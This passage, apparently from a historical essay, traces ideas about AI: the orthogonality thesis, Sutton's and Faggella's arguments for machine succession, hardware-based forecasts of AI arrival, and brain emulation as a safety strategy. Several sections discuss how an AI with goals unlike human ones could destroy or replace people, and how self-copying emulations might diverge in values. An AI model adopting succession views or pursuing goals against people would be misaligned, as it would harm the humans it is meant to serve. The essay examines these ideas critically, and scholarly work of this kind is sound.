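Yudkowsky was also optimistic at first. In an e-mail exchange in December 1998, he argued that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, people can rely on post-Singularity minds to be bound by the same reasoning. His correspondent was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent people are wicked. The correspondent accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise what is good, but thought it might still not be motivated to do it.

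Yudkowsky's reasoning at the time, as he later reconstructed it, was a kind of wager. If moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover it, and if it doesn't, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one. Either way, there is nothing to lose by building the AI quickly. The wager leaves out the case his correspondent had described, in which a machine knows what is good but does something else.

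Good had nearly made the same assumption in 1982, when he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of designing an ethical one. That plan works only if the first machine already wants to answer honestly.

Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, one of several autobiographical essays from 2008, he describes his 2001 self as "fighting a rearguard action against the truth". He gave the alternative more and more weight but kept finding new justifications for the same plan. He wrote his long 2001 paper on Friendly AI during this period. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates the real break to late 2002, when he accepted that he had avoided changing his plans for six years and was not ready to build an AI.

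The 1998 e-mail is good evidence of his original view. The main evidence for when and how he changed it is his own recollection, written six years later in essays meant to teach readers how to admit mistakes. He describes giving up a view of his own, so it would go too far to say that he was answering Moravec. But that view included the same comforting idea as Moravec's, that greater minds would take care of what matters.

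Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments with Yudkowsky's proposed next step. He understood the plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful system. Legg thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious group would probably not be first. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky answered that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," meaning that Friendliness could not be a separate part of the machine.

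Legg was right about the order of events, since companies built very capable systems long before anyone had a robust solution, but that does not answer Nesov.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom generalized the correspondent's doubt. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He wrote "more or less" partly because a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal.

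A superintelligence could therefore care only about counting grains of sand or making paperclips. Bostrom added that an AI could be much stranger than an alien. An alien would presumably have evolved, and so would probably want things like food or safety, but a machine might not want even those. Combined with his argument that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same resources, the thesis explains how an extremely capable machine could destroy people without malice. By then this view was standard in the field. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing the same year, cite many researchers for the claim that a self-improving AI whose goals differ from ours could be disastrous.

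Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can object that perhaps nobody can fully understand that something is wrong without being moved to avoid it. A superintelligence would then understand morality better than we do and behave better too. Bostrom could accept all of this, because his thesis is about skill at reaching goals, and a machine might plan brilliantly without whatever faculty makes moral knowledge motivating.

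Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that this defence has a problem. The case for danger needs a machine with general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about the narrower skill of choosing means. A machine that can reason about anything can presumably also reason about whether its goals are worth having. This is a good reason to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would pursue paperclips without ever questioning why. It doesn't show that the machine would arrive at human morality, because it would need some standard for judging its goals, and that standard might be as strange as the goals.

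The other main objection is about which minds people will actually build. Bostrom's thesis covers every possible mind, but engineers do not pick minds at random. They train current models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, so the models' goals (as far as they have any) are likely to resemble ours in many ways. Moravec expected something similar, telling Platt that robots would learn everything they know from people and that their goals and methods would be "imitations of ours".

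This objection seems right, and it limits what the thesis can show. According to the thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good values, but this does not establish how likely a particular system is to have bad ones. That likelihood depends on how training works, and training can also teach a model something its makers did not intend. The thesis is mostly useful against the 1998 wager, and arguments for a high risk of disaster need further evidence.

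### Succession today

The best-known defender of Moravec's view is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Sutton used Moravec's line about bowing out and urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession will happen: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can impose one plan on it; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

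These steps make a fairly strong case that machines will become powerful, although the first describes current politics more than a law of nature. They do not show that people should welcome the result. To argue that people should, Sutton compares machines to children, whom parents try to give good principles without planning their whole lives. Every generation hands the world to successors who will change it, and few people would want the values of 1700 made permanent.

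The appealing comparison between machines and children has limits. A new human generation does not usually threaten the lives of the old one. Children also inherit a human nature from their parents, which is a large part of how values are passed on, and the dispute is over whether machines would inherit anything similar.

Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1993, and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has since built a more demanding position around it. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future. He wants it to be conscious, which would rule out Good's zombie world, and he favours international coordination so that a race does not produce an unworthy one. The best argument for this view is that caring only about human minds seems arbitrary. If a being could understand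 and enjoy far more than we can, its species is a poor reason to discount it. Moravec (1989) had already written of "human chauvinists" in *After Life*, and the physicist Max Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist".

Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist because they treat human extinction as acceptable or desirable as long as something better follows. The best argument against them is that, even if a digital mind would matter as much as a person, its existence would not justify getting rid of people who already exist and have not agreed to go. Those who favour succession sometimes reply that it could be peaceful and voluntary. Moravec made a similar case to Platt, saying that people would choose each new robot on the free market and that he expected the final takeover to be painless. But someone who buys a household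 robot has not agreed to let machines from space take the planet. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want all this progress, Moravec answered, "they'll get used to it!"

Torres also makes this charge against the field of existential risk. Bostrom originally defined such a risk by what it would do to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that covers posthuman descendants and perhaps machines. Under that definition, our species could vanish without an existential catastrophe if its successors flourished. This is a fair reading of the definition. Early AI safety researchers did not always reject the idea that humanity would have heirs, though they did reject Moravec's confidence that those heirs would be good.

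Describing machines as humanity's heirs was useful because anyone who took the idea seriously had to ask what the machines would value and who should decide. Anyone who trains a model now has to answer some version of both questions. But the framing also distorted the problem by presenting replacement as inevitable. Moravec ended *Mind Children* with a call for people to choose their goals and guide evolution, but by 1995 he was comparing people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

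Some readers acted on that fatalism. Torres embraced the Singularity after Kurzweil's books presented it as unstoppable, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to slow down in the 1990s. No one can count the people who might have worked on prevention and decided it was hopeless. But Moravec had a workable research question in 1993: how to write laws into a machine's motives and test whether it follows their spirit. He treated the answer as a way to make humanity's retirement comfortable.

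## Comparing computers with brains to forecast AI

Scientists who wanted to give dates in their books about the future could not derive them from physical law. Moravec based his on a calculation about the eye, which he set out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a paper in the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

The retina detects edges and movement in an image and sends signals to the rest of the brain through the optic nerve. The nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying signals from one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, so it makes about ten million detections a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large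 as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated a date from how fast computers were improving. In 1998 an AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to run on. Matching the brain would require 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. If computing power kept doubling every year, as it had recently, that would take until about 2016. If it doubled every 18 months, the date would be 2024, and if every two years, 2033. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

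The figure of 10^14 is rough, and in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that the retina is a fair sample of the brain, and it scales from one to the other by volume. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count instead would have put the brain at a million MIPS, slower than the chess computer Deep Blue.

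Moravec used Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its chess chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, though, so the comparison would have supported an estimate ten times higher or lower just as well.

Because computing power grows exponentially, such errors have a limited effect on the forecast date. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only seven to ten years. Moravec's own forecasts, listed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), show that the date depends more on how much somebody will pay for the computer.

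| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| 1988 (*Mind Children*) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 (*Robot*) | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

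Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. In 1974 he had charted transistor prices falling a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate the higher estimate accounts for ten years of the delay in his forecast. Most of the rest comes from assuming a home computer instead of a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. By 1998 he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when real ones were plentiful and cheap.

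### Kurzweil's extension to 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020, and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

To date the Singularity, Kurzweil compared the computing capacity of all machines with that of all people. He projected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy a machine capable of 10^26 calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. The world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines. Each year's new machines would therefore have a billion times the capacity of the whole human population, and he set the date at 2045.

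The arithmetic is correct, but the threshold of a billion is arbitrary, and a threshold of a million would have given an earlier year. The projection also requires 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months, and the price of computing has fallen much more slowly than that since he wrote. The larger problem is that he counted computing capacity as intelligence, so his date assumes the software will be ready when the hardware is.

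### Bostrom and Legg

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He used Moravec's figure as a lower bound on the brain's computing power. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations per second.

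The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 could perform 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that if computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower bound for the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access. He was more careful than Kurzweil about this doubling trend, known as Moore's law, and thought it had little predictive value beyond about fifteen years.

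These hardware forecasts were accurate, although the computers that reached the predicted speeds could not think. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and Summit, another American supercomputer, passed 10^17 in 2018.

Legg's estimate has been unusually stable. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and traced the belief to a book by Kurzweil that he read in about 2001. The book claimed that computing power would grow exponentially for decades, and that the amount of data in the world would too. Legg reasoned that if both claims were true, algorithms that could use more computing power and data would become steadily more valuable, so people would have a growing incentive to find them. He expected that by the mid-2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

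This is a better argument than Kurzweil's, because it gives a reason to expect the software.

### Where the algorithm comes from

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought that computers were already fast enough in the 1970s and that the field lacked ideas. He told a reporter in 1977 that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had similarly written in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes both men in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of AI safety.

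Moravec raised the software question himself in the essay *The Age of Robots*. He judged that AI programs had imitated some rational thought, but that this was "only about one millionth of the problem". He thought copying the nervous system directly would be slow, because examining a working brain is tedious. (Scanning a whole brain to run it is a separate proposal.) He expected the fastest progress to come from building robots that had to cope with the world.

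Moravec replied to McCarthy by pointing to the history of computers in AI research. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, barely the brainpower of an insect on his scale, because laboratories had lost funding and bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. On this account, thirty years of disappointing results showed very little about the quality of the researchers' ideas, because nobody could run them on an adequate machine.

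He also argued that faster hardware changes which programs are worth writing. When ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using features programmers had designed by hand. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Forty years of progress in computer chess required a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions a machine could examine.

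Chess is a convenient case because the rules are fixed and every game ends with a score. But later developments mostly support Moravec. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, learned by backpropagation, which researchers had used since the 1980s. Two graphics cards and a large collection of labelled photographs made it work far better than before. In this case, cheap computing let researchers discover which of their existing algorithms was good.

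Some readers drew a more alarming conclusion from the same numbers. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raised the possibility that the "secret sauce" of AI might be found after the computing needed to run a human mind had already become cheap and plentiful. Whoever found it could then run many minds at once, without waiting for better chips. This possibility is known as a hardware overhang, and it would give Good's intelligence explosion more computing power at the start.

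An overhang requires the missing idea to arrive long after the hardware. AI companies found that larger models worked better and bought chips as fast as they could, so algorithms and hardware improved together. An overhang was worth considering in 2008, but the argument for it relied too heavily on a single missing idea.

### From running a brain to training a model

Moravec and Bostrom estimated how much computing a mind uses while it runs. A machine that learns must also be trained, which takes far more computing. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10^14 operations per second does about 10^23 by the age of thirty. OpenAI used roughly that much computing to train its language model GPT-3, released in 2020. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but could not do most of what a thirty-year-old can. Either Moravec's figure was too low, or GPT-3's training produced less learning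 per operation than a child's brain does, perhaps because evolution had already provided some of what the child would otherwise have to learn.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers would have enough computing to train an AI as capable as a person. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her report, she chose several biological quantities, or "anchors", that might indicate how much computing this would take. One was all the computation in the brains of every animal that has ever lived, on the theory that evolution needed that much to produce us. She gave the anchors different weights and combined them with a projection of how quickly developers would get access to more computing.

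Cotra's anchors closest to Moravec's method started from the brain's computing power and added a time horizon, meaning how long a model has to act before it can learn whether it acted well. A lesson that takes a week requires about 600,000 times as much computation as one that takes a second. Cotra estimated the training computation for horizons from seconds to years.

Her projection of computing had three parts: how much developers would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how much less computing a given result would need as algorithms improved. Multiplying the three gives the growth in "effective" computing. Her central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s.

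The forecast now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated progress in algorithms. In 2025, John Crox compared it and Tom Davidson's 2023 revision with later data. Both were close on spending and the price of computing. Both also assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the models.

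The review describes the gap in the forecast as a factor of about a trillion. Developers would need 22 years to close it at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computing a network needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress on harder problems, because researchers could not aim directly at a benchmark for human-level AI. Later work found that efficiency instead improves faster at the frontier than on easy tasks such as matching an old score, where researchers have already made most of the available gains. Cotra had written that she had spent the least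 time on this part of the model, and a pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, cited that statement as a reason for doubt well before the later data were available.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, so he thought AI would come sooner than the 2050s. According to the review, he was right about the direction, but no such method had appeared by 2026. Developers had mostly enlarged and refined the kind of system that Cotra was already measuring.

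Crox's numbers also bear on the old argument between McCarthy and Moravec. More computing contributed a factor of about 3.6 to the 10.7-fold yearly growth, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 3, or nearly half the progress measured in doublings. But the algorithms improved through a long series of steps, many of them tested on the new hardware, whereas McCarthy had wanted breakthroughs from scientists like Einstein to come first.

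### How the dated predictions fared

Good, who founded the tradition, repeatedly changed his forecast. Muehlhauser records that in 1962 Good guessed the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and in 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years. Other researchers were not much better informed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent correctly expected them to take more than 50.

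Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three compared trends in computing power with the brain. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from a close group of 1990s futurists who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded with people who did.

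Contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection, so they may simply have known where to find predictions from their own circle. Either way, the 18 forecasts are hardly independent judgements.

The circle's predictions about other technologies were worse. In *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) introduces his retrospective on forecasts that Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others made in 1995, on subjects including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Drexler came last. He had expected working molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen patients by 2026, and none of these exists. Yet in *Engines of Creation* he had expected a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public five years after the book was published. He seems to have been much better at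 judging what could exist than how soon people would build it.

Assessments of Kurzweil's dated predictions vary widely. In The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who marked a sample for *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) and an earlier exercise gave lower marks. They split about evenly on the predictions for 2009, a result the organiser considered pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead, and rated more than half of those for 2019 strongly wrong. *Futurist predictions*, a review of several forecasters, puts his accuracy at 7 per cent.

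The accuracy scores depend heavily on how strictly a marker reads vague predictions and whether something that exists in a laboratory counts as being in common use. The volunteers' results are probably the most informative, because Kurzweil did not choose the volunteers. The decline in accuracy from the 2009 predictions to the 2019 ones is consistent with forecasts being less reliable when they reach further ahead.

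One reader who had graded both sets of predictions commented under *Assessing Kurzweil* that he thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. This casts some doubt on a method that starts from hardware. Kurzweil correctly forecast that "massively parallel neural nets" would be in wide use, a prediction that would have seemed easy to dismiss in 1999.

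*Futurism’s Track Record* finds the same pattern over a longer history. Futurists who respected known physics usually judged what was feasible far more accurately than educated people of their time did. But they were often too optimistic about dates and were poor at foreseeing social consequences.

### Being right for the wrong reason

A forecaster can get the date right by luck, so it helps to check the reasoning separately.

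Moravec's predictions about computing power and AI were both fairly accurate. In 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to his figure of 10^14 and some years ahead of his deadline. Such a card reaches that speed only on work it can split into many parallel parts, so the match with his general-purpose MIPS is loose. Capable AI arrived in the same decade. He also expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers with big sets of examples and then copy the result into many smaller machines, which is roughly how companies now produce and distribute AI models.

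He was wrong about the economics. He thought human-like AI had to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, because a machine that did one person's work would not justify spending more. But as he himself pointed out, AI can be copied, so a company can spend billions training a model if millions of customers will use it.

Hans Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would acquire abilities. He pictured human skills as a landscape slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines now prove theorems far better than they do housework, but they also hold long conversations, which his picture implied would come near the end.

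Bostrom's forecast could still come true, since the first third of the century ends in 2033, and it looks much more likely than it did ten years ago. His reasoning about software has held up less well. He correctly expected machines to learn their abilities from experience, but wrongly expected the method to come from neuroscience, which would reveal a few learning rules that engineers could copy from the brain. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". The large language models behind the current boom all learn by backpropagation.

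By contrast, Cotra's account of what would drive progress has held up better than anyone else's here, but her date was decades late. She gave less than a 10 per cent chance to AI arriving as soon as the typical forecaster now expects. Like a forecast that is too early, one that is too late can do harm, because it gives funders a reason to prefer slow investments such as training students. It is hard to tell whether hers delayed anything.

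Legg may turn out to be right about both. He has also become more precise about what he is predicting. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives minimal AGI the same odds by that date as he gave Patel for human-level AI. Minimal AGI means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. His old date now applies only to the weaker kind, and a critic could fairly ask whether he meant something stronger by "human-level" in 2001.

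Other forecasters have moved closer to him for different reasons. By 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most forecasts of human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. One newer approach is based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. Such estimates can be made and checked without knowing how many operations a retina performs. The research group METR found that models had progressed from tasks lasting seconds to tasks lasting hours. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, guessed that models would need to complete tasks of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously improve themselves.

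Moravec based his estimate on the retina because in 1998 he had no capable machine to measure. His framing was productive in that it led to workable questions about real systems. It led researchers to track how much computing AI programs use, what it costs and how efficiently algorithms use it, and Crox could correct Cotra's forecast because people had kept those records. Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 led to much less. It attracted readers, including some who went on to run AI companies, but gave them very little to measure before that year.

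## Uploading and brain emulation as a route to safe AI

Moravec compared computers with brains to estimate when machines would catch up with people. He also proposed that people who did not want to fall behind could move their minds into the machines. Two decades later, some AI risk researchers hoped that his plan could make the first machine intelligence safe.

### The robot surgeon

In *Mind Children*, and in an article that Moravec adapted from it, a patient lies awake while a robot surgeon places a hand on the surface of their brain. Instruments in the hand record the signals passing between neurons in the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that reproduces them. The patient tests the program by holding down a button, which makes electrodes override the tissue with the program's signals. The patient should notice no difference. Once they are satisfied, the surgeon makes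 the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient opens their eyes in a new one.

The slowness of the operation supports an argument about personal identity. Someone who loses a thin layer of brain and gets a working replacement seems to be the same person, and no layer seems to matter more than the others. The patient never loses consciousness, so it is hard to say when they could have died. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec called the conclusion "pattern identity", meaning that a person is the pattern and process in their head and body, whatever material carries it. He compared a person to a sentence, which stays the same however many books contain it. He also accepted the strange consequence that if a machine makes two copies of someone and an operator immediately destroys one, nobody has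 died, but if the copies live apart for a year first, destroying one would be murder.

Pressing the button cannot show whether he is right. The patient's remaining neurons receive the same signals either way, so the patient would report no difference even if the simulated tissue felt nothing. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that such a loss of experience is unlikely, because a patient whose experience was fading would be badly wrong about it while reasoning perfectly well. His argument makes the loss seem odd but does not rule it out.

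People interested in safety could mostly ignore this dispute, because they needed an emulation to act as the original person would, with the same values and judgement. The button does test behaviour, but only for a small piece of brain and a short time.

### Copies and wages

Moravec pointed out that people could copy a mind running on a computer, or run it a thousand times faster, so that a year of thought would take less than nine hours. He mainly wrote about the adventures this would allow. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy* magazine, Hanson (1994) asked how such minds would affect the economy. He thanks Moravec and Vinge for their comments on drafts and credits the Extropians mailing list with many of the discussions behind the article, so the line of influence is unusually clear.

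Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent program would be very hard. Programmers can move an old program to a new computer without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in. He thought that engineers who understood single neurons or synapses could similarly copy a whole brain without knowing how it produces intelligence.

Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer. A copy of the lawyer needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once. If the copy could earn enough to pay for its hardware and still find life worth living, the lawyer might agree to make it, and an investor might lend the money. If contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and one capable emulation would accept $20,000, copying that emulation stays profitable until competition has pushed pay down to about $20,000. By then most contract lawyers might be copies of one individual.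 Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares could still gain, and he advised his readers to diversify their investments.

Copying also selects for certain values. If one emulation in a thousand copies itself every month and its copies do the same, while the others never do, the copiers are a majority after ten months. Hanson expected the typical emulation to value life even when it is hard or short, and to regard the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party. He also worried that anyone who stole a single copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

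Hanson's article raises a serious problem for people who later proposed uploading as a way to make AI safe, though he made no such proposal himself. Emulations might start with human values, but competition could soon change which values were common. He was not very worried about emulations revolting, which he compared to short people killing all the tall people in one night, and thought the best protection was to let emulations live and trade with everyone else. He also wanted faster work on uploading, since a delay would mean cheaper computers and a more sudden change when uploading arrived.

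### Scan, interpret, simulate

FHI turned uploading into an engineering question. In May 2007 it held a two-day workshop in Oxford for experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Attendees included Hanson and two writers on nanotechnology, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) combined the results into a roadmap and cited both Hanson's article and *Engines of Creation*. It also quoted a rule from Nick Szabo, another regular on the Extropians list, that designers of a technology that nobody can build yet should list their untested assumptions, along with experiments that could reduce the uncertainty. Drexler's rules for exploratory engineering had mainly required consistency with known physics.

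Emulation has three stages. Technicians first scan a brain, which in practice means preserving it after death, slicing it very thinly and imaging every slice. The workshop's consensus was that each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies the types of cell and estimates how strongly the cells affect one another. Finally, a computer simulates the brain, together with a body and surroundings for it to act in.

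Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. An engineer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logic, without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in the current don't affect the logic. If brains have a similar level, at which smaller details don't matter, a model at that level is enough. If small molecular events keep changing what the whole brain does, emulation is infeasible. Nobody knew which level would be enough, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for many of them, and when a computer costing $1 million would provide it.

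| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Date if supercomputer trends continue | Date if ordinary computer trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons firing | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations in each part | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

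Most participants in an informal poll placed the level of detail needed to emulate a brain within a range across which the required computing power varies by a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the brain's electrical state is enough, and that emulation of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier.

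The slower dates have been more accurate. For a budget of $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom moved the slower dates about 19 years earlier and the faster ones about 11, which gives 2023 and 2008 for the second row. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022. Computing power has therefore arrived roughly on the slower schedule, and the delays have come from the first two stages and from biology.

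Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over AI as a research goal, because its endpoint was well defined, while nobody could measure how far away AI was. They also listed AI among the technologies that might arrive before emulation.

### A safer first machine

The roadmap gave scientific, economic and philosophical reasons for studying emulation, and left social consequences for later. Other people were already asking whether emulation would be safer than AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave three reasons to think it would be: people would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, the emulation would inherit human motives, and the transition might be slower.

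The point about motives mattered most to people who accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very capable machine could have almost any goal. Nobody knew how to write human values into a program, but an emulation of a decent person would already have them, including values its makers had never noticed. A project could then emulate some careful researchers, run them quickly and ask them to work out how to build safe AI. A hundred emulations running at a thousand times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year.

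Human values are not all that safe. People with great power often abuse it, and nobody has ever had the power to make a million copies of themselves. But even a flawed person wants food, company and a habitable planet, so an emulation would still be less dangerous than a machine that cares only about paperclips.

Speed and copying are more of a problem. In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued from emulation, the form of AI he understood best, and again expected competition and trade to spread the gains. Yudkowsky answered that emulations could run thousands of times faster than people and experiment on their own circuits, which could lead to the sudden takeoff he feared. If he was right, emulations of human brains would start with some good values, but people would have little time to check whether those values lasted.

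Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of SIAI explained how the experiments might go in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Magnetic stimulation of one part of the brain can improve working memory, apparently by making its neurons more or less excitable. In an emulation, excitability is a number that an experimenter can change. The experimenter could try thousands of settings on thousands of copies, keep whatever worked and restore the original after each failure. Some of the improved versions might also have slightly different values, which a memory test would not reveal.

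Carl Shulman, who also worked with SIAI, had raised a related danger in 2010. Emulations that copy themselves might evolve into groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the rest, as cells in a body do. Such a group could coordinate far better than any human organisation. This would help it solve global problems if it wanted to, but would be dangerous if it did not share other people's values. Hanson's comparison with short people does not address this danger, because short people disagree with each other about nearly everything.

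The objection that did most to cool interest was that work on emulation could lead to "neuromorphic" AI first. Researchers mapping brains would learn how parts of them work long before they could copy a whole one, and AI developers could use those discoveries to build systems that borrow some of the brain's methods without reproducing any person. Such AI might be as hard to understand as a brain and have none of a person's values. Bostrom added that emulation would not remove the danger from AI, since somebody would presumably still build AI afterwards, and people would have to survive two transitions instead of one.

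Whether emulation is worth attempting first depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing disaster if it comes first. Suppose also that emulation has a 10 per cent chance of causing disaster, but that the emulated researchers reduce the later risk from AI to 30 per cent. People then survive both transitions 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI comes first. But if a failed attempt at emulation produces neuromorphic AI with a 70 per cent risk, the attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than about 60 per cent of the time. Nobody had good estimates for any of these figures.

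Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", meaning faster work on whatever reduces risk than on whatever increases it. People interested in safety could not settle whether emulation would reduce risk or increase it.

In 2023, with language models improving quickly, the Foresight Institute held a workshop to revisit brain emulation as a safety strategy. Supporters hoped that software based directly on human brains would be aligned with human values for that reason alone. The argument was much the same as before, but language models were now a visible competitor, and supporters had perhaps only a few years to develop emulation.

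### Flies, mice and language models

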